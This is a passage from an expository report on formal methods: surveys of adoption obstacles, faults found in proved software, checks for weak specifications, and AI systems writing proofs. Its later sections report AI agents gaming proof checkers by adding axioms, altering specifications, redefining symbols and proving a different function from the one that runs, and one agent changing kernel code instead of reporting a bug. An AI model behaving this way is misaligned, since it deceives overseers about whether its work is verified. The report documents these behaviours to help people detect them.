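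Only 22 percent of the answers mentioned people without previous experience, and half of those people worked alongside experienced colleagues. This leaves about seven projects in which the whole team was new to the techniques, and the averages don't show how those projects went. One completely inexperienced team worked at FeliCa Networks, a Japanese company that makes chips that let mobile phones serve as tickets and electronic purses. None of the team's 50 to 60 members knew VDM++, a relative of the notation that British Aerospace had used for its gateway. They received training in Japanese and advice from an outside consultant, then wrote a 677-page specification and checked it by review and by running test cases on it. The company considered this highly effective. The project is good evidence that a large team can learn to write formal specifications with help, but it doesn't show that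 such a team could also do proofs.

About a quarter of the participants in the 62 projects complained that tools were not robust enough or lacked commercial support, and others cited missing skills and the high cost of starting. One wrote that many developers are "builders" who don't want to specify everything. Bicarregui and colleagues noticed that very few published reports describe a second project, although 75 percent of their respondents intended to use similar methods again.

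### The same complaints since 1993

Several other surveys let readers compare obstacles over time. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) reports 216 responses, collected between 2017 and 2019, to a survey that asked people to rate seven obstacles. It also describes two older studies, a 1993 questionnaire by Austin and Parkin and 2001 interviews by Snook and Harrison at five companies.

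*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) went to 170 selected experts and received 130 answers, three of them from Turing Award winners. It also mentions a 2013 survey by Davis and colleagues about barriers to formal methods in the aerospace industry.

| Year | Study | Who answered | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Austin and Parkin | over 100 people in industry and research | no convincing evidence of savings; changing established processes |
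| 2001 | Snook and Harrison | five companies | understanding and writing specifications |
| 2009 | Woodcock and colleagues | participants in industrial projects | tools; skills; cost of starting; little evidence on costs |
| 2013 | Davis and colleagues | 31 people at nine aerospace organisations | education; tools; industrial environment |
| 2020 | Gleirscher and Marmsoler | 216 users and researchers | large systems; skills and education |
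| 2020 | Garavel and colleagues | 130 experts | expertise; ease of use; speed of tools |
| 2025 | Oliveira and colleagues | 31 users | designing proofs; slow tools; poor error messages |
| 2025 | Brugger and colleagues | 29 experienced users | expertise; slow tools; explaining the work to others |

The obstacles listed for Garavel and colleagues come from the summary by Brugger and colleagues. Skills and tools have appeared as obstacles in nearly every study since 2009. Doubts about cost have also persisted. Austin and Parkin noted a lack of evidence for savings in 1993, and ten of the 29 people interviewed for the 2025 study named the balance of cost and benefit as a barrier.

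Tools may have improved even though users continue to complain about them. Woodcock and colleagues still list basic needs such as version control and support for several platforms. In 2025, users wanted to see which facts a solver had used and to step through a failed proof as they would through a program. Users who ask for these features already have tools that work well enough to make them want more.

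Maintenance seems to show the biggest change. It was the least worrying of the seven obstacles in Gleirscher and Marmsoler's 2020 survey, but one of the five main barriers in Brugger and colleagues' 2025 interviews. At least part of the difference is due to who took part. The interviews covered only users of proof, while the survey also covered users of model checkers, who have no proofs to repair and seldom rated maintenance as a tough challenge. Users of theorem proving rated it as tough more often. More people may also now work on proofs old enough to need repairs.

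Survey results also depend on how the questions are asked. Gleirscher and Marmsoler's list didn't include cost, so respondents couldn't rate it, but several added a lack of resources themselves.

### The people who gave up

All these studies have trouble reaching people who tried formal methods and stopped. Gleirscher and Marmsoler's figures allow a rough count. Of their 216 respondents, 36 had never used formal methods in any field, and 19, including ten of those 36, didn't intend to use them in future. So only nine of the 180 users, or 5 percent, planned to stop.

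Very likely, more than 5 percent of engineers who try formal methods give up. Gleirscher and Marmsoler advertised their survey partly in groups and mailing lists devoted to formal methods and safety, and they estimate that fewer than 2 percent of the people they reached took part. Engineers who quickly gave up on a verifier have probably left those lists or never joined them.

This absence also changes which obstacles seem important. Suppose 100 engineers try a verifier, and 70 stop in the first month because they can't find out why their proofs fail. The other 30 continue, and half of them later have trouble maintaining their proofs. The figures would be:

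| | Share of the 30 who stayed | Share of all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped because of failed proofs | 0% | 70% |
| Had trouble with maintenance | 50% | 15% |

A survey of the 30 would make maintenance look like the main obstacle, although more than four times as many people had failed earlier for another reason. The numbers are invented, but surveys are biased in this direction whenever people leave early. The difficulties of the first weeks matter most to a company that wants to train its first engineers, and surveys of experienced users are likely to underestimate them.

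Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey gives a little evidence about people who stop using formal methods. Respondents who planned to use formal methods less in future rated deficient tools as their top obstacle, while respondents overall ranked the size of systems first. Most of those planning to cut back had not stopped completely, but their answers are probably closer to those of people who have. Their answers also fit the remark about engineers who hit a barrier and go back to familiar tools.

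People who have never tried formal methods are even harder to reach. The engineers at BAE Systems who didn't want to learn an annotation language are a rare example, and they were only one team. By contrast, about 62 percent of the 130 experts thought that trustworthy systems probably or definitely can't be designed without formal methods, a view that few ordinary development teams are likely to share. In *Formal Methods in Industry*, ter Beek and colleagues (2024) publish testimonies from companies on several continents, but they chose people who use or have used formal methods, and they aim to show how important the methods are.

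### Reported and demonstrated obstacles

Other kinds of evidence confirm some of the reported obstacles. Amazon's records show that unstable proofs cause delays, and the tests with temporal logic show that specifications are hard to write correctly. For these two obstacles, the interviews mainly add that the same problems occur in many other projects.

The claim that proof requires rare expertise has much less support, although it is the most common complaint in the interviews. It is plausible, but no experiment has tested it on newly trained engineers. One interviewee said that verification is "many orders of magnitude" harder than writing software, which is clearly an exaggeration. Even two orders of magnitude would be a factor of 100, far more than Klein's cost ratio of two to three. That ratio measures cost rather than difficulty, however, and describes work by specialists.

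The claim that proof usually costs more than it is worth is also an opinion. It may be right for most software, but it is no better supported by comparisons than the claims that proof saves money.

Surveys can also miss an obstacle, because people can only report the mistakes they have noticed. An engineer who leaves "always" out of a formula and sees the check succeed has no reason to report a problem. Several people interviewed by Brugger and colleagues knew of this risk and compared their specifications with documents or test cases. One of them said that specifications are harder to understand than the code.

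## Faults found in formally specified or proved software

Several researchers have looked for faults in programs with formal specifications or proofs. In the proved programs, nearly all the faults they found were outside the part the proof covered.

### Sixteen faults in three proved systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three prototype programs that keep copies of data on several servers. Researchers had written and proved IronFleet in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar in Coq.

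The group read the code and the specifications and noted what might be missing. They then ran the servers with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted writes to disk and returned false errors from the operating system. When they found a fault in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they did the same with known faults from unproved systems. They found 16 faults:

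| Location | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication code | 5 | a server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Disk code | 3 | a crash at the wrong moment destroyed saved data |
| Limits on memory and message size | 3 | a server stopped answering because a message was too large to send |
| Specification | 2 | a check in an example program could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | a tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

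The first 11 faults concern the layer between the proved code and its surroundings, and nine of them made servers crash or hang. Verdi, for example, saves a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 operations. Its unproved disk code removed the old snapshot before it had safely stored the new one, so a crash in between lost the data. The developers had treated saving as a single step, much as the track model treats a robot getting permission and entering as a single step.

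One fault occurred in code generated from a proved function. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the function that lists them ran out of memory and crashed. The proof showed that the list would be correct, but it didn't cover how much memory the function needs to build it.

The group spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with each other, and found none. They also sampled a year of fault reports from four unproved systems in wide use. Of about 550 faults, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. This suggests that the proofs worked where they applied, although Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems are much larger and have many more users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a reply on a system safety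 mailing list, Derek Jones (2017) objects that a fair comparison, which nobody made, would give another technique the same resources and see which produces the more reliable software.

The 12 protocol faults are about 2 percent of the reports. Storage and management tools account for 390 of them, and the proved prototypes had few such functions. A protocol fault may be much more serious than a fault in a management tool, but a team that proves only its protocol can still expect most of the usual fault reports.

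Fault counts from seL4 also suggest that proof finds errors in the code it covers. According to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015), the developers found 160 faults in the C code, 16 of them by testing and 144 during the proof. More thorough testing might have found some of those 144, but the figures don't show how many.

### An air traffic display with fewer faults after delivery

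Most ordinary teams will write specifications long before they prove any code, so they also need to know what specification achieves without proof. Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, studied this with CDIS, which shows air traffic controllers in London information about flights, weather and airport equipment. Praxis, the company behind SHOLIS and Tokeneer, delivered it in 1992. Its engineers specified the system formally, then designed some modules formally and others informally, with hardly any proof. Finney (1998) reproduces the figures:

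| | Formal design | Informal design |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 102,326 | 78,278 |
| Changes due to faults before delivery, per 1,000 lines | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Faults per module in unit testing | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Changes after delivery, per 1,000 lines | 0.58 | 1.61 |

The formally and informally designed code needed almost the same number of changes before delivery, but in the next two years the informal code needed nearly three times as many as the formal code. The formal modules therefore don't seem to have started with far fewer faults, but fewer of their faults went undetected until after delivery. The formal modules had 97 percent of their changes before delivery, compared with 93 percent for the informal modules.

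Pfleeger and Hatton suspected that the formal specification had led to simple, loosely connected modules, which are easier to test. But they found such modules throughout CDIS, whichever design method the engineers had used, so this simplicity can't explain the difference between the two columns.

Explanations other than formal design are at least as plausible. Praxis used formal design mainly for the critical modules and gave those to its best developers. It designed the user interface informally, and people notice faults on a screen quickly. The contract also required tests that executed every statement in the program. Pfleeger and Hatton therefore found no quantitative evidence that formal design alone produces better code. Modules designed only in the notation VDM needed 25.2 changes per 1,000 lines before delivery, more than the informally designed modules.

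IBM's claims about CICS, its transaction processing software, are weaker still. The company reported about 2.5 times fewer problems in code specified in Z during the first eight months after release. Finney points out that the comparison code probably included a lot of old, heavily used code, which attracts more reports.

Two separate teams developed British Aerospace's gateway, one with a formal specification and one conventionally, which allows a better comparison. The engineer who wrote the formal specification asked questions that exposed an exceptional case missing from the customer's requirements. The conventional team missed this case. Their finished program then failed several of the formal team's tests, and the late repair made its structure far more complicated. Without those tests, the fault would have reached the delivered product. This is only one fault in one small program,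 but it shows how a formal specification can help even without proof.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Once a team does prove its code, everything depends on whether the specification demands enough. Suppose a function should sort a list of numbers, and the engineer specifies that the result must be in order:

```
for all i, j:   0 ≤ i < j < length(out)   ⇒   out[i] ≤ out[j]
```

A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this. An empty list has no positions i and j, so there is nothing that could be out of order, and a verifier accepts the function immediately. The engineer can add requirements, but the obvious ones still leave gaps. For the input 3, 1, 3:

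| Requirements | Wrong result they still allow |
|---|---|
| in order | the empty list |
| in order, same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| in order, same length, same set of values | 1, 1, 3 |
| in order, each value as often as in the input | none |

The last row needs one more formula, which also makes the separate requirement on length unnecessary:

```
for all v:   count(v, out) = count(v, in)
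```

Even this may be too weak for a warehouse. If the function sorts waiting robots by priority, it may return two robots with the same priority in either order, so the one that arrived first could wait behind the other.

IronFleet had a specification of this kind. Its server recognised repeated requests and ignored the copies, as most application developers would expect, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched it off by changing seven lines, and every proof still succeeded. A request to add one to a counter could then have added two. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correct behaviour didn't include this guarantee, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Whether or not this counts as a fault, a user who hears only that the server is proved correct would probably expect each request to take effect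 once.

The other specification fault was a simple mistake in Chapar. An example program reads a post and, if the post is there, reads the photo that belongs to it. It should then have checked that the photo was there, but it checked the post again, so the check could never fail.

### Assumptions that prove anything

A proof can also succeed because its assumptions contradict each other. Suppose one engineer adds to the track model that a loaded robot needs at least 3 metres to stop, and another adds that every robot stops within 2 metres. With b for the braking distance of a loaded robot, the obligation for the unguarded "enter" event, which lets a second robot into an occupied section, becomes

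```
b ≥ 3,  b ≤ 2   ⊢   n + 1 ≤ 1
```

No value of b satisfies both hypotheses, so the solver can't find a counterexample and the proof succeeds whatever the goal is. The solver therefore proves every obligation, even though the model now permits the collision.

The contradiction is obvious here, but Bosch's engineers reported that inconsistent conditions are often hard to spot. A single function's preconditions can also contradict each other, in which case the verifier accepts any code inside the function, because no call can satisfy them.

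### Code outside the proof

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reviews 32 systems, from compilers to a tunnel control system. One of them, CoCon, manages the submission and review of conference papers. Its developers proved in Isabelle that users can't learn more about confidential reviews and decisions than the rules allow. They then translated the proved core automatically into Scala and put a web interface around it.

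When a second conference used CoCon, a fault appeared in the system's web interface, which nobody had proved. The fault could reveal private information, which the proof of the core was meant to prevent. That proof had taken three person-months. The web application took longer, including six person-months from two master's students.

Quark, a web browser, was designed to make such faults less harmful. All access to the network, for instance, goes through a small proved kernel, and the proof assumes that an attacker may control any other component exposed to web content. A few hundred lines of proved code provide guarantees about a browser of about a million lines. If the kernel runs out of memory, it crashes without violating any of the proved properties, since a browser that has stopped can't leak anything. The same kind of crash is a serious failure for Verdi, whose purpose is to keep a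 service running. It would also be serious for a moving robot, unless a separate mechanism applies the brakes when the controller stops.

Huang and colleagues provide a good collection of such cases but not a fault rate. They count a system as deployed if it is publicly available on the web. At least one of their 32 systems, the social network CoSMed, is a research prototype without a user community, so few people have had a chance to find its faults.

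Proving a model does not narrow the gap between model and code that Amazon's engineers acknowledged. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells testing, describes the same gap in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses.

The compiler can also introduce faults into a program whose source code has been proved. CompCert reduces this risk because its translation is proved too. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that none of CompCert's known faults were in the proved parts. Most were in the last stage, which prints the assembly instructions, and systematic testing could have caught many of them. The paper also puts the number of faults many orders of magnitude below that of ordinary compilers, which seems too generous. Fonseca and colleagues cite a test of 11 compilers that found more than 325 faults, 11 of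 them in CompCert. The other ten compilers averaged about 31 each, only three times as many, although the testers may not have examined all of them equally.

### What seL4's proof takes for granted

The developers of seL4 publish a list of what they haven't proved. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these assumptions:

| Subject | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | about 340 lines on ARM processors are correct |
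| Start-up code | about 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct initial state |
| Hardware | it behaves as the model describes, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | the assembly code manages them correctly, so they don't affect the kernel's behaviour |
| The kernel's own use of virtual memory | the developers have identified every condition needed for memory to behave normally |
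| Devices with direct memory access | there are none, or they never overwrite the kernel |
| Hidden channels (confidentiality only) | the model includes every way in which information can leak |

The developers know that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. The time an operation takes might reveal something about one program's secrets to another. The proof of confidentiality is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

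The assumption about virtual memory is unusual because the developers proved the conditions they listed, but Isabelle can't check whether the list is complete. They ask readers to trust that it is.

A team that builds a product on seL4 is most likely to violate the assumption about direct memory access. Many network cards and disk controllers can write to memory without going through the processor. If the team adds such a device with an unproved driver, a mistake in the driver can make the device overwrite the kernel, even though the team has not changed the kernel's code.

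Later work can remove some of a proof's assumptions. The original article, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled program matches the C code, if the team uses the right compiler settings. A forum answer, *Which code is verified?*, explains how to find out what the proof covers, which is easier to check than in most projects. Every function that the kernel calls in a certain generated C file must have a proof or an explicit assumption, or the kernel's proof fails.

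The developers also assume that Isabelle checks their proof correctly, but consider an error there very unlikely and advise readers to worry about the other assumptions first. The three tool faults that Fonseca and colleagues found support this, since none was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed at startup. The build tool read Dafny's first message, which listed no errors, but ignored the second, which reported the crash. It therefore declared the program verified, and would have done the same for any program. In another case, a user who interrupted Dafny on Linux or macOS saw a message that there were no errors.

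### Checks a newcomer can do in an afternoon

A newcomer is most likely to miss a weak specification or contradictory assumptions, because both make proofs easier. An engineer who has struggled with a proof obligation for two days and then sees it succeed has little reason to be suspicious. Newcomers may also overlook the code around the proof, since the verifier's output doesn't cover it. An error in the prover's logic is much harder to find, but also the least likely of these problems.

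The best low-effort check of a specification is to break the program on purpose. In the sorting function, the engineer replaces the body with "return an empty list" and runs the verifier again. If the proof succeeds, the specification is too weak. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that does this automatically by changing conditions, blocking updates and removing statements at random. For three functions in IronFleet, it needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable the handling of repeated requests without breaking a proof. A person who knows what the code is for can be quicker, by finding the lines that prevent a repeated request from counting twice and deleting them. A proof that still succeeds after a deletion doesn't always indicate a problem, because some lines only make the program faster.

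Engineers can test a specification on examples that it should accept or reject, as they can with temporal formulas. The lists in the table above would be enough for the sorting function. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that someone other than the specification's author write these tests, because the author is likely to forget the same case in both the specification and the tests.

To check for contradictory assumptions, an engineer can ask the tool to prove something false, such as 1 = 2. If the proof succeeds, either the assumptions contradict each other or the tool is broken. This test would have exposed the fault in IronFleet's build tool. If the proof fails, the assumptions may still be contradictory, because the prover may be too weak to find the contradiction. A concrete example that satisfies all the assumptions shows that they don't contradict each other. Animation requires such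 an example, so the track layouts that took Capgemini's team several attempts also showed that the conditions they satisfied were consistent. Stepping through the model can also reveal other problems, such as the deadlock in Nancy's convoy.

Engineers need ordinary tests of the surrounding code under bad conditions, such as repeated messages, half-written files and a full disk. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults, then built tests that detect 13 of them. Because they built the tests after finding the faults, the figure doesn't predict how many faults the tests would detect in another system.

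None of these checks requires much skill in proof, but none of them replaces measuring the delay of the real track sensor.

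## Trials of AI systems that write specifications and proofs

Newcomers have struggled most with finding invariants and completing difficult proofs, and AI systems have become much better at proofs since 2025. How much this helps an ordinary team depends on the task. An AI system can prove that existing code meets a given specification, write the code and its proof together, or write the specification from a description in words. Published scores are highest for the first task and lowest for the third, although the benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison.

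### Proving existing code

Proofs of existing code are the easiest to score. A benchmark supplies a program and a statement about it, the AI system writes a proof, and a proof assistant or verifier checks it. One benchmark, VeriSoftBench, contains 500 statements from 23 software projects in Lean. In an earlier evaluation on 100 of them, Google's Gemini 3 Pro proved 65. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, reports that Claude Code and Codex proved between 93 and 100 of the same statements, at about $0.70 to $1.60 each. These coding agents, from Anthropic and OpenAI, edit files, run tools and try again when something fails.

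A stricter check, which rejects proofs that rely on unapproved axioms, accepted only 82 to 89. The difference may not be the AI's fault, because some of the projects' own lemmas contain unproved gaps, and any proof that uses them inherits the gap. Lwin's employer developed its own proof framework, but Lwin had no reason to exaggerate these scores, since the framework had to beat them. A bigger doubt is that the agents may have seen the original proofs in training. The software around the model also matters a lot. The same model proved 93 statements in Codex and 67 in OpenCode, another agent program.

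Scores for Dafny are also high. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that success at pure Dafny verification rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. The test removes annotations such as loop invariants from a program, and the AI has to restore enough of them for the proof to succeed. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96 percent includes every program that at least one of several models solved. The best single model reached about 89 percent, which is the fairer figure for a team that uses one model. Many Dafny benchmarks also use tiny programs. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that the textbook tasks in earlier benchmarks average 19 lines.

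### Writing the code and the proof together

Bursuc and colleagues mainly tested a harder task they call vericoding, in which the AI receives a formal specification and writes both the program and the proof. In September 2025, the AI succeeded on 82 percent of the specifications in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Most tasks concerned a single function.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on whole projects. The researchers translated parts of 43 existing code repositories into Lean, with 2,705 specifications that people had reviewed. An agent solves a project only if it proves every specification within 90 minutes. In August 2026 the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, solved 27 of the 43 projects when it wrote the code itself and 25 when it was given the code. The runs cost about $67 per project.

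The newest systems would probably score higher than this. Lwin used newer models, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, wrote a development of about 28,600 lines with strategic guidance from a person.

GPT-5.5 proved 87 percent of the individual specifications in Vero, so it often failed a project because of a few difficult ones. In a project about a digital piggy bank, all the agents proved the same 17 specifications and failed to prove the same six. Each of the 17 concerns a single operation, for example that only the owner can smash the piggy bank. The six concern every state the system can reach, so their proofs need an invariant that can't be derived from any single operation. For the track section, a specification of the first kind would be "enter refuses a robot if the section is occupied". One of the second kind would be "there are never two robots inside", which is the safety property an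 engineer wants.

Letting the agent choose the code can make proof easier. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. It then proved all 250 specifications in those projects, compared with 201 for the original code. The replacements were legitimate because the specifications included no speed requirements. A robot controller's specification would have to include a time limit.

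### Writing the specification from words

A specification is much harder to score than a proof, because no tool can check whether a formula expresses what people want. Two benchmarks from 2025, CLEVER and VERINA, compare the AI's specification with one written by people. CLEVER requires the AI to prove that the two are equivalent, write a program and prove the program correct. The success rate on the whole task was only 0.6 percent. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* that such a score reveals little about specifications, since the AI may have written a good one and failed at a later proof.

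Their own test, COINS, checks a specification against examples. It puts the input and output of a correct run into the specification, and an AI tries to prove that the specification accepts them. The AI then tries to prove the same for ten wrong outputs per problem, and the specification fails if it can be proved to accept any of them. The wrong results listed for the sorting function in the previous section could serve as these outputs.

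The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, passed the test on 28 percent of 164 short programming problems. Specifications written by experts did hardly better. With the same AI as prover, only 30 percent of them passed the first half of the test, which uses correct examples. The low score therefore reflects weak proofs at least as much as weak specifications. None of the models is newer than 2025. They also received a working program along with each description, so the test doesn't show what they could do with the description alone.

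### Specifications that copy a bug

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on programs that may be wrong, since that is usually why an engineer wants a proof. The models received a requirement in English and a C program, but were not told whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, which average 33 lines, 903 were faulty. The models wrote specifications as annotations in the code, and Frama-C tried to prove the code against them. A good specification should make the proof fail for a faulty program.

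In one example, a shape starts as a single cell, and at each step it grows by all the cells next to it. The program computes the number of cells directly:

```
return  2·n·(n − 1) + 1
```

When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a specification with the code's formula, and the proof succeeded at once. Given the requirement as well, it wrote a specification that described the growth step by step, which is closer to what the customer asked for, but Frama-C couldn't complete the proof. Copying the code did no harm here because the code is right. If the programmer had typed n + 1 instead of n − 1, the program would return 13 cells for n = 2 instead of 5, and the proof would still succeed with a specification copied from the code.

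The models wrote a specification that matched the requirement and exposed the fault in only about a quarter of the faulty programs. The true share may be higher for GPT-5.5, because human reviewers judged 15 of a sample of 50 of its specifications to be right, while the automatic test confirmed only seven. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which probably lowered the scores.

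The results for GPT-5.5 allow a rough estimate of how much a successful proof is worth when the AI wrote the specification:

```
correct programs accepted:   126 of 500  =  25.2%
faulty programs accepted:     33 of 903  =   3.7%

if half of all programs are correct:
25.2 / (25.2 + 3.7)  ≈  87%
```

About one in eight accepted programs would therefore be wrong. Of the 33 faulty programs that passed, 27 had a specification that matched the program's wrong behaviour, and the other six had one that was too weak. A failed proof is even weaker evidence about whether a program is correct, because three quarters of the correct programs failed too. An AI method that reasons about the program in ordinary language, without a proof, was better at predicting whether a program met its requirement.

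Price is no longer an obstacle to trying these systems. *SpecAgent* (2026), which writes such annotations for C programs, takes an average of about 28 minutes and $0.62 per program. The paper compares this with the five months that people spent specifying and verifying a parser for security certificates, but the average doesn't show how much time or money SpecAgent would have needed for that parser.

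### What a proof checker stops

An AI system that can't find a proof may look for another way to make the tool report success. Ye and colleagues and Lwin describe many of these, and the proof checker alone stops only the first kind in this table:

| What the AI does | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Writes a step that doesn't follow | the proof checker |
| Leaves a gap, or adds an axiom | a list of all axioms the proof uses |
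| Changes the specification | restoring the original text before the check |
| Changes the meaning of a symbol in the specification | a search for suspicious definitions |
| Proves something about a different function from the one that runs | a ban on the command that separates them |
| Writes a specification that is too weak or copies the code | tests with examples, or a careful reader |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. Suppose the specification for a robot is

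```
stopping distance ≤ gap to the next robot
```

In Lean, an AI could add a definition that makes "≤" true for any two numbers of the kind the specification compares. The specification would look the same, but the proof would succeed even for a robot that needs ten metres to stop and has only one. Lean accepts the definition because it is legal and adds no axiom.

Ye and colleagues consider the case in the fifth row the most serious. An agent had to write a function that finds the cheapest route through a network. It defined the function as "the cost that the specification asks for", which Lean allows in a proof although no computer can run it. It then used a Lean command to attach an ordinary algorithm for the computer to run instead. The proof was therefore trivial and didn't cover the code that ran. The results agreed with the reference program on 20,440 test networks, so testing would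 not have exposed the trick, and neither would a stronger specification. Vero now rejects any submission that uses that command.

Some of the rejected proofs were not attempts to cheat. Vero rejected 368 results based on the list of axioms, mostly because the agent had let Lean's compiler calculate an answer instead of giving the checker a proof. At least some of those statements were true. A team has to know that such a list exists before it can decide which axioms to accept, and a beginner who sees "no errors" probably won't look for it.

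### An operating system kernel in 102 days

In the most impressive AI-assisted project so far, two specialists at MIT verified xv6, a small teaching operating system kernel which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). They worked mainly with Claude Code and took 102 days, including the time to build their own proof framework. If both worked on it full time, that is about seven person-months, or roughly one per 1,000 lines. The full seL4 proof took 32 person-months per 1,000 lines. The two projects proved different properties, but that alone can't explain such a large difference in effort.

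The proof has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for every line of the kernel, compared with 27 for seL4. Proof length is therefore no longer a useful measure of the human work involved. The project also found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the processor.

The main theorem describes what a user sees. If somebody types "echo hello world", for example, the system may print only "hello world" or one of certain error messages. A person can judge such a statement without reading the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't need to check the specifications of internal functions as carefully, because the main theorem can't be proved if those specifications don't fit together. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system prints anything, so they ran the system to confirm that it does.

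Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to contribute a lot. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper, and they designed the overall plan and many of the abstractions themselves. For the file system, an agent at first described every operation in terms of the bytes on the disk, which made the specifications too long to work with. They forced it to introduce the concepts of a file and a directory, after which it could finish the proofs. Several times an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to its goal. Each time, the researchers concluded that they hadn't fully understood the problem themselves, discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal.

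Some of the failures would have been dangerous with less experienced supervisors. Early in the project, agents changed specifications to make proofs easier, until the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files. Another agent couldn't prove a function correct and didn't notice that it contained a bug, so it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom.

The worst case was a theorem that the file system survives a crash. The theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it did not show that a user's saved files would survive. The proof was valid. An agent had recorded the problem in a long project document, but nobody had read the document in full, and the researchers learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

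The most encouraging result for an ordinary team may be that an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the xv6 kernel. Adapting seL4's proofs to one new feature took about a person-year. That feature was a much larger change than most of those to xv6, but most teams make small corrections every week.

### Collins Aerospace and the incubator

Collins Aerospace, which leads one of the teams in DARPA's PROVERS programme, wants to make formal methods usable by people without expertise in them. Tahat and colleagues ask in their slides of May 2026 whether "traditional product engineers" can produce and maintain high-assurance systems with AI and formal methods. They report results for the technology but none for the engineers.

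Their example is the Isolette, a temperature control for an incubator. The AI assistant read 37 pages of English requirements and wrote more than 40 contracts for the parts of the system. It then repaired the application code until it compiled and a verifier accepted it, which took less than 20 minutes and needed only general approval from a person. Without help, Codex had worked for 33 minutes and hadn't completed a single block of contracts. The team attributes the improvement to reusable rules for translating requirements. In simplified notation, one of them would work like this for the track section:

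```
requirement:   If the section is occupied, the signal shall be red.
contract:      assume occ;   guarantee signal == Red;
```

The translation rule works because the sentence already specifies exactly what must happen and when. Bosch spent about 300 hours improving its requirements for the cruise control, and a translation rule doesn't make such improvements.

The team also weakened the comparison by testing its rules on the Isolette, the same system whose solved examples it had derived them from. The earlier and later demonstrations used different versions of the AI model, so part of the improvement may come from the newer version. The slides describe no trial with product engineers and no change to a finished system, so producing and maintaining systems this way remain aims. The team next plans to try the assistant on an example from its partner DornerWorks.

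### Trials with students

There seems to be no published trial in which working engineers without training in proof used these tools on their own software. The closest evidence, from students, is mixed.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes a trial with seven master's students who had used Dafny for six weeks. Each had to complete the specifications and invariants of six small programs, such as one that reverses an array, both by hand and with an AI tool. With the tool they succeeded in 86 percent of the tasks, clearly more than by hand. The programs came with tests that only a correct specification could pass. An engineer with a new controller would first have to decide what it should do and write those tests.

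*Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* mentions a less favourable experiment, in which access to an AI assistant did not improve the correctness of specifications in the B method. Today's assistants are much better than the one tested, but the two results also fit the pattern in the benchmarks, where AI helps most when someone else has decided what to prove.

### Whether cheap proof removes the obstacle

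Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI will make formal verification mainstream. His main reason is economic. For most software, a proof has cost more than the bugs it would prevent, so companies were right not to pay for one. If AI makes proofs cheap, they become worthwhile for far more programs. The AI's mistakes in proofs do little harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI tries again. AI also writes more and more code, which Kleppmann would rather see proved correct than reviewed by people. He accepts that someone must still define the specification correctly, but thinks this is much easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand. The xv6 project, finished less than a year later, supports his claim about the cost of proof.

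Yang and colleagues, by contrast, say that writing a precise and sufficiently strict specification often takes more effort than verifying the program. Their own work is poor evidence for this, since experts wrote and reviewed all 164 specifications for COINS in several person-weeks, roughly an hour or two each. But those specifications covered short functions with clear descriptions. In a real system, often nobody has decided what the software should do in every case. The engineers at BAE Systems had no requirements for individual functions, and Amazon's team had to run experiments to find out what its old authorisation engine did. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, counts eliciting requirements and building the first model among the most poorly supported activities in software development. On this view, making proofs easier to produce may even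 make things worse, because a team can now get a convincing proof of the wrong statement in an afternoon.

Kleppmann seems to be right about small, well-described components, and his critics about systems whose requirements are still unclear. At MIT, proofs that took little human effort also helped people find the right specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes gave an agent a rough specification that they expected to fail, because the failed proof showed them which cases they had missed. Finding those cases would not justify weeks of work on a manual proof.

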